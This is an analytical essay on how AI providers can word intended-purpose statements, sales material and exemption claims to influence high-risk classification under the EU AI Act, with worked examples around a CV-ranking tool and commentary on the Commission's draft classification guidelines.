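# Strategic drafting of technical documentation to steer AI risk classification

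## How documents decide which rules an AI system faces

Several laws sort AI systems into risk classes and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the company that makes it writes down. For example, the Act's strict rules apply to a program that reads job applicants' CVs if its maker describes it as a tool for ranking applicants, but not if the maker describes it as a tool for filing the CVs' contents in a database for recruiters to search.

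Both verdicts come from *Employment*, a page of worked examples by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Each is sensible for the product it describes, but one piece of software can fit both descriptions. On the same page, the Commission applies the strict rules to a tool that lets recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and returns a shortlist of matching profiles. A recruiter searching a CV database is doing something close to that. So the provider (the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) has some room in how it describes the product. The organisation that uses the tool, here an employer, is the deployer. Strategic drafting means using that room to obtain a lighter risk class without changing what the system does.

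### The classes and the two routes into the strict one

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, followed in December 2026. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful but subject to most of the Act's duties. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

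The gaps between these levels vary in size. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, build in event logs and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. A provider that successfully claims an exemption for the same system only has to write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and this difference creates much of the incentive to draft strategically.

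An AI system can become high-risk by either of two routes. One is product safety law, which covers an AI system that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product must also be assessed by an outside body, as is usual for medical devices and industrial machinery. The European Union narrowed this route in 2026. According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not qualify. This wording gives the provider's description more weight, but the amended Act still treats a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the provider describes it.

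The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, and the hiring tool belongs here. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specified uses within each area count. For instance, a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording relates to employment, but it does not select anybody, and the Commission places it outside the list.

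On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of both routes in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For listed uses, the Commission calls the system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". In law, this means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical file. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform any of four kinds of minor or supporting task, unless they profile people. The list route depends more on the provider's own words than the product route does, because it has no equivalent of the dangerous-failure rule to bring a badly described hiring tool back into the high-risk class.

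Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates these models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. If a start-up builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's model, the model's developer must meet the duties for models, and the start-up must meet the duties for high-risk systems.

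### Who writes the documents and who reads them

Providers write nearly all the papers on which a classification rests.

| Document | Writer | Readers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, sales material | Provider | Buyers and deployers | At sale |
| Exemption assessment | Provider | National authorities, on request | Before sale |
| Entry in the EU database | Provider | Authorities, deployers, the public | Before sale |
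| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities and outside assessors | Before sale, with updates; kept for ten years |
| EU declaration of conformity | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities | After the conformity assessment; kept for ten years |
| Model card (a short account of a model's uses, test results and limits) | Model developer | Anyone | Usually at release |
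| Safety and Security Framework | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | During development and use |
| Data protection impact assessment | Organisation responsible for the personal data, often the deployer | Data protection authority, in some cases | Before the processing starts |

The Safety and Security Framework comes from a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. It covers the company as well as the model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must describe in the framework who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk.

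For the hiring tool, the exemption assessment matters most. The European Commission expects it to state the intended purpose and explain why the system falls under a listed use, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must finish the assessment before the product goes on sale, but nobody outside the company has to read it then. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market, may ask for it later. The Commission only encourages deployers to look the system up in the database before they buy.

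A provider must write an assessment and register its system if the system falls under a listed use and the provider claims the exemption. A provider that decides its system falls outside the listed uses has to do neither under these provisions, so inspectors have less to examine even though the provider is making a bolder claim.

Classification is also difficult because a system can be high-risk before it is in use, so the provider classifies it based on a plan, without seeing how employers will actually use it. The Act partly addresses this problem: the European Commission explains that a deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This would apply to an employer that bought a CV database and rebuilt it as a ranking tool.

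National authorities do most of the supervision, but the AI Office's role is growing. The amending regulation gives it sole charge of many systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group, and of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The regulator reading the documentation for a large developer's own assistant may well be the AI Office in Brussels.

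### Why the law lets providers classify themselves

Providers classify their own AI systems, and authorities supervise them but don't approve the class in advance. Wesley Horion, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, says this was a deliberate choice by the legislators, not a loophole. He says they wanted to reduce administrative burdens and avoid routine reliance on outside assessors for classification. Horion's firm advises companies on the Act, so he has an interest in this view, but the official texts support it at least on reducing burdens. The Commission defends the short list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most AI systems in the eight areas an unnecessary burden. The legislators gave a similar reason in 2026 when they cut back what providers of exempted systems must enter in the database, though they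 kept the registration requirement because they considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance".

Speed is a likely argument against approving classes in advance. An authority would have to examine every AI product that came near the eight areas, including the many that turn out to need no action, while the products waited. It would have to examine a product again whenever the provider added a purpose.

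It is harder to establish whether a shortage of outside assessors drove the original choice, though the shortage was a concern by 2026. The European Union's amending regulation lists the late arrival of national conformity assessment frameworks among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also simplifies the approval of new assessors and, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, lets bodies that already certify other regulated products assess high-risk AI in those products under certain conditions. These measures respond to a shortage of assessors, which counts against any proposal to send every classification to an outside body soon, but they do not prove what legislators had in mind in 2024.

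But self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the provider, which knows the system best, also gains the most from a lighter classification. Horion himself observes that the way a company describes a system "will directly determine its regulatory status". He concludes that self-assessment raises the stakes for providers, though this is true only if somebody eventually checks the assessment.

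### When the rules start to apply

Nobody has had to check yet, because the high-risk rules have been delayed. The rules for listed uses were due on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the first original deadline.

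Late technical standards were a main cause. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in preparation. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing guidelines on classification. The draft appeared in May, and the consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final text by the end of 2026. That text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

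Providers are therefore writing their descriptions under draft guidance, for duties that begin in a year or more. Because the Act has no enforcement record on high-risk classification, evidence about how organisations behave when they classify themselves has to come from other laws and industries.

### Telling strategic drafting from its neighbours

Suppose the CV tool's brochure described it in spring as a way to rank candidates, but by autumn described it only as a way to organise applications. From outside, a customer or an inspector would see the new wording and a lower risk class, but at least four different things could explain the change.

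The company may have removed the ranking feature. That is honest narrowing, and the law should welcome it, because a less risky product now carries fewer duties. Or the company may have kept the feature and honestly misread the rules. Such an error is plausible, since even the Commission's page of hiring examples exempts the CV database as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the point of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. A small firm without a lawyer is likely to make worse mistakes.

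The company may instead have used strategic drafting, keeping the ranking but choosing words that make it sound like filing. The phrase "organises applications by relevance" might achieve this, and the company could defend each word. Finally, the company may falsely state in its technical file that the tool does not rank anyone. An inspector can refute that by running the software.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) observe that firms can try to avoid a law's requirements through its scope, its exemptions or its categories. They add that little such avoidance had yet come to light under the AI Act.

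Four questions help to sort such cases, and the same four apply to the evidence from other fields:

1. Did the description change?
2. Did the class change?
3. Did the function stay the same?
4. Is there evidence of intent?

A case counts as strategic drafting only if the answer to all four questions is yes. For honest narrowing, the answer to the third is no, because the product changed along with the words. For an honest error, the first three answers can be yes, but the fourth is no. All four answers may also be yes for a false statement, so telling a slanted description from an untrue one also requires comparing the document's claims with what the system does.

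Some of these questions are harder to answer than others. Showing that a description changed requires an earlier version, and a product that was carefully worded from the start has none. The best substitute is often a document the same company wrote for a different reader, such as a sales presentation that can be compared with the exemption assessment. Establishing function requires access to the system, or at least to people who use it. Intent is the hardest to establish, and the evidence usually comes from internal messages, successive drafts or a witness.

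Intent also matters in law. An authority can order a provider to correct a wrong class whatever the reason for it, but the European Commission ties the penalties for misclassification, meaning a lighter class than the law requires, to cases where the provider did it to circumvent the rules. Strategic drafting differs from misclassification. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider's documents define, so a clever rewrite may sometimes change the legally correct class as well as the class the provider claims. In that case the provider has broken no rule, but the people the tool ranks are no better protected, and the fault lies in how the law defines the class.

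## Wording the intended purpose of a system

Parts of the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) of the AI Act let a provider choose its system's risk class by how it describes the system, while other parts limit that freedom.

### What counts as the intended purpose

The definition refers to the use "intended by the provider", so a customer's plans do not count. The provider's own plans count only if they appear in information it supplies. If a company expects employers to rank applicants with its filing tool but never says so, then on a literal reading, ranking is not part of the tool's intended purpose. The company's internal emails could show that it meant to get round the rules, which matters for penalties, but they are not among the materials that define the purpose.

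Those materials are the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements, and the technical documentation, as the European Commission recalls in paragraph 10 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Engineers and lawyers tend to write the instructions and technical documentation, while sales staff write for buyers, who want to hear how much the product can do. Because the Act counts both, a provider that wants a lower risk class has to stop its sales staff from advertising features that would lead to a higher one. The definition does not require statements to be in writing, so a remark at a product demonstration may also count, though an authority would struggle to prove it later.

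The technical documentation may be missing in the cases that matter most, because only providers of high-risk systems have to draw it up. A provider that has described its product as something less risky may have none, and an inspector would have to work from the manual, the website and whatever customers have kept.

The purpose also includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can narrow it by stating where and how customers may use the product. Article 3(12) does not distinguish between conditions that the software enforces, such as by blocking comparisons between two applicants, and conditions that appear only in the documentation, such as a line in the manual that tells recruiters not to rely on the order of a list.

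Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that a provider can expect from ordinary human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but a system whose intended purpose keeps it out of the high-risk class stays out even if the misuse is easy to predict. A recruiter who sorts applicants by a search score may therefore be using one product as intended and misusing another that works identically but has a different manual.

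### Naming a neighbouring task

The simplest way to steer a system's risk classification is to state its intended purpose as a task closely related to the sensitive one. Hiring software performs many such tasks, since a tool that ranks applicants also organises, searches and displays their files.

Annex III limits how far a provider can lower a system's risk class by rewording its purpose. The list covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" to place targeted job advertisements, to analyse and filter applications, and to evaluate candidates, according to *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026), a seminar notice from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Replacing "rank" with "filter" therefore gains the provider nothing. "Match" is not much better, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include job-matching tools that score, rank or shortlist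 candidates, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. To reach a lighter class, the provider has to describe the system as handling files and avoid describing any judgement about people.

Paragraph 11 of the draft guidelines is the main obstacle to such a description. The European Commission expects the provider to describe what the system can do as well as what it is for, and to leave no ambiguity about its scope and intended use. A provider that lists a function for sorting applicants by fit has described ranking, even if it lists the function under another heading. If the provider omits the function, it departs from the guidelines, and every customer who opens the product can see the omission. But the guidelines are not binding, and paragraph 11 does not state which risk class follows from an incomplete description.

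Part of the difficulty is that a vague description can be true. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, an analysis of when two AI systems count as the same under the Act, Ferrario (2026) observes that an artefact's function can be described at different levels of detail, and that a broader description fits more artefacts. "Handles job applications" is accurate for both a filing cabinet and a ranking engine. Ferrario recommends that providers report the intended purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test. For example, no inspector could refute the claim that a tool "supports recruiters", but a single ordered list would refute the claim that it never orders applicants by suitability. Requiring such precision would not stop a provider from choosing a neighbouring task, but it would make many slanted descriptions false and therefore easier to punish.

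### Presenting a sensitive product as general-purpose

A provider can also describe a product so broadly that no sensitive use stands out. For example, it might sell applicant-ranking software as an assistant for "working with documents". The description may be accurate, because the software can also compare tenders or summarise reports. The provider can then argue that it never specified a high-risk use.

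When the Act passed, it was unclear whether this argument worked. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of how the Act applies to systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say it is unsettled whether a provider's own account of the intended use is enough, or whether authorities may also look at how customers use the system.

The European Commission takes a position between these two in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system counts as high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. To avoid this, the provider of a broad product has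 to state what the product is not for.

A provider may forbid sensitive uses in its terms of service while its sales staff keep pursuing customers who want those uses. An HR department might see a sales presentation about faster hiring and then accept terms that prohibit using the product in hiring. If an authority later asks questions, the provider can cite the terms.

The Commission rejects this in the same paragraph. A provider cannot just state that high-risk uses are excluded if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials", and the Commission's list of materials adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to those in Article 3(12). This rule is probably the guidelines' strongest defence against strategic drafting, because the provider cannot satisfy it without giving up some sales.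 For example, a company that tells HR departments not to buy its product for hiring loses the departments that wanted it for that purpose.

Paragraph 12 has a gap, however, because the Commission wrote it for general-purpose systems and systems with several purposes. A provider that describes one narrow task and mentions no others has not presented its product as broadly applicable, so the paragraph's rule about silence does not clearly apply. To argue that the system is also intended for a neighbouring task, an authority has to rely mainly on the weaker wording of paragraph 11.

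All of this could still change, because the European Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even so, Secure Privacy, the compliance vendor, expects market surveillance authorities to start from the draft, and expects providers who depart from it to need a reasoned file as well as a defensible legal argument.

### One ranking program, three sets of documents

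A program could score documents by how well they fit a written brief and list the highest scores first. Given CVs and a job advertisement, it would rank applicants. Its provider could market it in any of three ways without changing the code.

| | Sales material | Instructions for use | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | Promises to show recruiters their best applicants first | Explain the score and how to set the criteria | Allow use in hiring |
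| Filing tool | Promises tidy, searchable applications | Mention a "relevance view" without explaining it | Do not mention ranking |
| General assistant | Promises help with any document; one slide for HR teams shows applicants in order of fit | Explain how to upload documents and a brief | Forbid use in hiring decisions |

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help desk for the Act, gives a six-step checklist. Four of the steps have the same answer for all three products. The program is an AI system, assuming it infers its scores with a trained model. It is not a product or safety component under the product safety laws. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply to any version whose purpose includes ranking, since scoring individual applicants from their CVs will usually amount to profiling. The transitional rule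 in the last step does not cover the program if the provider first sells it after the high-risk rules begin to apply. The remaining two steps are identifying the intended purpose and deciding whether it falls under a listed use.

The ranking tool is high-risk because the provider has specified ranking in its sales material and instructions, and Annex III lists the evaluation of candidates.

The filing tool is harder to classify. Its sales material describes an applicant database, which the Commission's examples place outside the strict rules. But Article 3(12) counts the instructions equally with the sales material, and the instructions mention a relevance view. Relevance to a job advertisement is a judgement about an applicant's suitability, so an authority has good grounds to conclude that the purpose includes ranking and that the tool is high-risk. The provider could still argue that the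 view only helps recruiters to search.

The provider's position would improve if it deleted the relevance view from the instructions but kept it in the software, because none of the usual documents would then specify ranking. An authority might reply that the on-screen text is also information supplied by the provider, since the heading "relevance" shows customers what the column is for. That argument seems sound, but Article 3(12) does not mention a product's interface, and no court has ruled on the point. So under the draft guidelines, which ask for clear descriptions, a provider might oddly do better with a narrow, incomplete description than with a broad, candid one.

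The general assistant is high-risk because of one slide, which shows HR teams how it ranks applicants. The provider also presents the assistant as suitable for any document, and under paragraph 12 the prohibition in the terms cannot undo that. If the provider withdrew the slide, stopped selling to HR teams, and repeated the prohibition in its brochure and instructions, hiring would no longer be part of the intended purpose under the draft. The assistant would then leave the high-risk class, even though it would still rank applicants for anyone who uploaded their CVs.

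The transitional rule complicates matters for products already on sale. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the European Union, 2026), a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Changing the brochure does not change the design, so a provider might sell the program as a filing tool before the date and promote it for ranking afterwards. Its claim to the grace period would be doubtful, though, because the recital refers to a high-risk system already on the market, and the provider had itself presented the filing tool as not high-risk.

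### When the customer changes the purpose

An employer that ranks applicants with the carefully limited assistant is using it outside its intended purpose. Article 25 can then make the employer the provider. In paragraph 14 of the draft, the European Commission lists the three situations in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party may take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
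- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these applies to the employer, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems. The rule makes sense because the employer chose the sensitive use, knows the vacancy and the applicants, and can stop at any time. Without Article 25, nobody would have the provider's duties for a use that the original provider had honestly ruled out.

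It is less clear what an employer has to do to modify an intended purpose. The original provider defines that purpose, and Article 3(13) already classes a use that departs from it as misuse. A company that builds the assistant into its hiring process and tells its recruiters to work through the ranked list has arguably given the system a new purpose, while a single recruiter who pastes ten CVs into the assistant has more likely misused it. The draft contains no test for the many cases in between. The Commission says it is preparing separate, more detailed guidelines on Article 25.

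An employer that becomes the provider takes on duties it may be unable to meet. It has to control the quality of training data it has never seen, document a design it did not choose and carry out a conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments address this problem. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing.

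The same paragraph exempts the original provider from the duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence written to keep a system out of the high-risk class can therefore also release the provider from helping a customer who brings the system into that class. The employer would then hold all the duties, and the original provider, which has the data, the test results and the engineers, would owe it nothing under this provision.

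One defence of the exception is that a provider that sincerely forbids a use should not have to support it, and an employer that wants a hiring tool can buy one from a company that accepts the duties. This defence is strongest when the employer understands the duties it is taking on. An employer that skims the terms may not learn that it has become a provider until an authority asks for its technical documentation. The exception also makes supervision harder, because an authority would have to find and inspect every employer that uses the product for hiring instead of inspecting one software company.

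Gardhouse and colleagues find this imbalance across the whole supply chain. The companies that provide general-purpose models usually have more technical expertise and resources, while the businesses further down know the setting better. They warn, based on experience in the United States, that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which can undermine it when those users lack practical control. They also point out that a model's provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once a customer connects the model to its own tools, so moving all the duties back to the provider would not solve the problem.

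Ferrario gives an example in which neither side has complete information. A company retrains a system that sorts emergency patients by priority, while the hospital's engineers make further changes that the company does not oversee. Clinicians come to believe they are using a different system, but the company insists it is the same one. A purpose statement written before the first sale would not be much help to a regulator deciding who was responsible for that system.

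An employer has a defence against the shift of duties if the provider promoted the assistant for ranking applicants. Ranking was then part of the intended purpose from the start, so the employer has not changed it, and the provider keeps its duties whatever it wrote in the terms. Customers therefore have a reason to keep the sales presentation.

### Who defines the purpose of a general assistant

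The hardest cases involve assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, whose users choose a purpose each time they use them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the user, not the general-purpose provider, therefore defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". A user whose purpose is high-risk may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

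This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the intended purpose by the provider's intention and the information the provider supplies, with no exception for general-purpose products. A user can define the purpose in the legal sense only after becoming the provider. If a system has not been classified as high-risk, Article 25 makes its user the provider only if the user has changed an existing purpose, which must have come from the company that sold the assistant.

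Article 25 does offer DLA Piper some support. It mentions general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently thought that such systems could exist and that someone other than the original provider could make them high-risk. But both are also possible under the Commission's reading, where an assistant whose provider consistently excludes high-risk uses is not high-risk until a customer changes its purpose.

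DLA Piper believes the draft largely confirms its view that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden. It also acknowledges that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which a provider may find hard to rebut. These statements are in tension because, if the presumption holds, the provider of a broadly marketed assistant bears the burden before anyone uses it.

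The stronger part of the Commission's reading is the rule that a provider cannot use a disclaimer to override its marketing. Article 3(12) expressly includes promotional materials and statements, so a provider that promotes a use has specified it. For many products, this already settles whether a use is part of the intended purpose. DLA Piper notes that many general-purpose providers name human resources, recruitment and public sector decisions in their marketing, all of which touch on areas in Annex III.

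The rule that an unmentioned use counts as intended is more open to challenge. It matters for a provider that advertises an assistant for general office work and never mentions hiring. Article 3(12) covers uses "as specified", and it is hard to describe an unmentioned use that way. The Commission relies partly on whether the use is reasonably foreseeable, yet Article 3(13) treats some foreseeable uses as falling outside the intended purpose. A court might also note that the legislators wrote a test based on capabilities elsewhere but not for the uses listed in Annex III. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, their 2026 ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images covers systems intended for that purpose and, separately, systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable result and which lack adequate safeguards.

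The best reply is that a provider can specify a use without naming it. A company that tells customters to use its assistant "for any task at work" has included the ranking of job applicants. This argument is convincing when a provider's claims are sweeping, but less so when they are vague. If the Court of Justice is ever asked, it seems likely to uphold the rule on disclaimers, and it might limit the rule on silence to providers that invited every use. Based on the text, the Commission's reading is the better of the two, even though it goes further than the definition in some cases.

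Both readings are harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Some agents are still easy to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails clearly in the high-risk class. It also describes agents whose class depends on where the customer uses them, such as a customer service agent that becomes high-risk once a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions.

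The intended purpose is harder to determine for a general agent with access to a company's email and calendar. A manager might ask it to fill a vacancy, and the agent might rank the applicants to do so, although the provider never mentioned ranking and the manager never asked for it. DLA Piper holds that the user defines the purpose, but it is hard to say what purpose this manager defined. The Commission's reading is clearer on this, because a provider that offers an agent for any office task without limits already has the duties for high-risk systems when the agent starts reading CVs. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. DLA Piper likewise reports that a company cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several limited tools if the combination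 shapes the outcome.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers of agents start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than a general statement of purpose. An authority could check such a list against the agent's behaviour far more easily than it could check a phrase like "office productivity". The inventory is easiest to keep accurate when the provider decides which tools the agent can use. When customers connect the agent to their own systems, an employer can add its applicant database a year after the purchase. The agent can then start sorting candidates even though neither company has rewritten any description of its purpose.

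## Claiming an exemption from the high-risk category

A provider that accepts its system falls under a listed use can still keep it out of the high-risk class by claiming the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The argument then shifts from what the system is for to how much it affects decisions. For instance, a company might concede that its software analyses job applications but argue that it only prepares the files for a recruiter. McCann FitzGerald says many organisations have looked to the exemption to avoid the high-risk class, but thinks the Commission's draft guidelines offer them limited relief.

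A successful claim also benefits the customer. The European Commission explains in the draft that neither the provider's nor the deployer's high-risk duties apply to a system that qualifies for the exemption. An employer that uses an exempted system has no duty under those rules to assign competent people to oversee it or to tell applicants about it.

### The general test and the four conditions

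Article 6(3) opens with a general test. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The test applies where the system meets any of four conditions:

- (a) It is intended to perform a narrow procedural task.
- (b) It is intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
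- (c) It is intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It is intended to perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

This wording does not make clear whether a provider must pass the general test as well as meet a condition. The European Commission says in the draft guidelines that meeting one condition is enough, without a separate assessment of the remaining risk. It also treats the list of conditions as complete, so a provider whose system is harmless but meets none of them cannot rely on the general test instead.

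The general test still matters because the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of that test. The Commission relies on recital 53 of the Act, under which a system materially influences a human or automated decision if it affects the substance of the decision and thereby the outcome. A provider that calls a task "procedural" therefore fails the condition if the task changes who gets the job. Laws in the United States make a similar distinction with phrases such as "substantially assist".

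All four conditions refer to what the system is "intended" to do, so the provider's description matters as much here as for the intended purpose. The Commission's examples show which descriptions it would accept. Most are easy to agree with, but a few are so generous that a provider with a doubtful case could cite them.

### Narrow procedural tasks

A task is "procedural" only if it involves no judgement. The European Commission accepts tools that change the format of data or sort documents into fixed categories, but not tools that score or rank material or label it "useful" or "less useful". To meet the "narrow" criterion, a tool must do no more than a clearly defined job.

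One clear case for exemption is a tool that checks whether an applicant for a legal post is a member of the bar. It compares a membership number with the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem. The answer may matter a great deal to the applicant, but the tool only reports a fact anyone could look up.

The Commission's exemption for a grade calculator is harder to defend. The tool calculates a weighted average of a student's marks over the year, which the teacher uses to inform the final evaluation. Yet the Commission says the tool determines the final grade, and elsewhere in the same chapter it classes AI grading systems that determine a final grade as high-risk. The best defence is that a weighted average involves no judgement, since teachers gave the marks and someone else set the weights. But software that only calculates an average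 may not be an AI system, because the Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output. The example is therefore most useful to providers whose calculators do more, such as adjusting for the difficulty of each exam, even though they have the weakest claim to it.

The Commission exempts a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already set, but not one that works out the necessary qualifications itself. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, cites this pair to show how small the difference between exempt and high-risk tools can be. A provider could describe both tools as "drafting job advertisements", but an inspector could tell them apart by entering a job title without qualifications and seeing whether the software supplies them.

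### Improving finished human work

Condition (b) depends on the words "improve" and "previously completed". A person must have finished an activity and reached a result, which the system may then only refine. The European Commission points out that the legislators chose "improve" rather than "review". A tool that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify. The improvement also may not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position.

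A writing assistant for promotion reports is a clear case for exemption. Managers decide whom to recommend, assign the ratings and write their reasons. The assistant then tidies the language and flags wording that may be biased, without changing a rating or an outcome.

A more surprising example is a system for checking suspected cheating in online exams, which the Commission exempts as an improvement to a completed human activity. A human supervisor notices a student looking away from the screen or typing oddly, and uses the system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The supervisor may then start a formal investigation.

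It is hard to see what the supervisor has completed, since a suspicion is only the start of an assessment. A report that confirms the suspicion adds new evidence against the student and may lead to an investigation that the supervisor would otherwise have dropped. Systems that monitor students and detect cheating during tests are listed as high-risk uses, so a provider could try to claim the exemption for such a product by adding a line to the instructions telling supervisors to note a suspicion first. The Commission also does not discuss whether the system profiles the student, although the system evaluates a named person's behaviour. The final guidelines should probably omit this example, or at least add further conditions to it.

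### Detecting patterns in past decisions

Condition (c) lets a system do more than the other conditions do. The European Commission explains that such a system may compare a human assessment with earlier ones, and a reviewer may use the comparison to change or replace the assessment. However, the human assessment must be complete, the system may only compare it with past decisions and not propose a new one, and any change must follow a "proper" human review. A proper review is meaningful and comprehensive, and covers the material behind the original assessment as well as the system's output. The system must therefore explain the discrepancies it flags.

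A tool that audits past hiring decisions clearly qualifies for the exemption. In the Commission's example, the tool checks anonymised scores, interview notes and outcomes for bias, and has no role in current recruitment. It cannot be profiling the recruiters or the applicants, because nobody can identify them from the data.

The Commission exempts a tool that tracks how each teacher grades over time. If a teacher who usually gives high marks for an assignment suddenly gives low marks for similar work, the tool flags the change, and a human assessor may adjust the grades. Recital 53 mentions checking a teacher's grading pattern, so the legislators clearly wanted to exempt something of this kind. But the Commission denies the exemption to a similar tool that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' decisions, because that tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics and so profiles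 them.

The distinction between examining decisions and examining the people who made them is clear enough in theory, but a report that one teacher's marks have become unusually harsh does both. If the school keeps the reports and uses them in the teacher's annual appraisal, the tool is evaluating performance at work, which is a standard example of profiling and also a listed use. In a similar example about benefits officials, the Commission makes the exemption depend on the tool not evaluating staff. A provider could write that restriction into its manual, but an authority would want to know whether the software produces a report for each teacher and who can open it.

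### Preparatory tasks

Condition (d) requires the task to be preparatory, which means it must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task may take place during it. The European Commission considers the task's role in the decision and how close it is to the final human decision. A system that supplies general information may qualify, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not, because it plays a decisive role.

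A tool is clearly preparatory if it gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. The Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it instead gives legal answers tailored to an individual's application, even though the official remains responsible for the decision.

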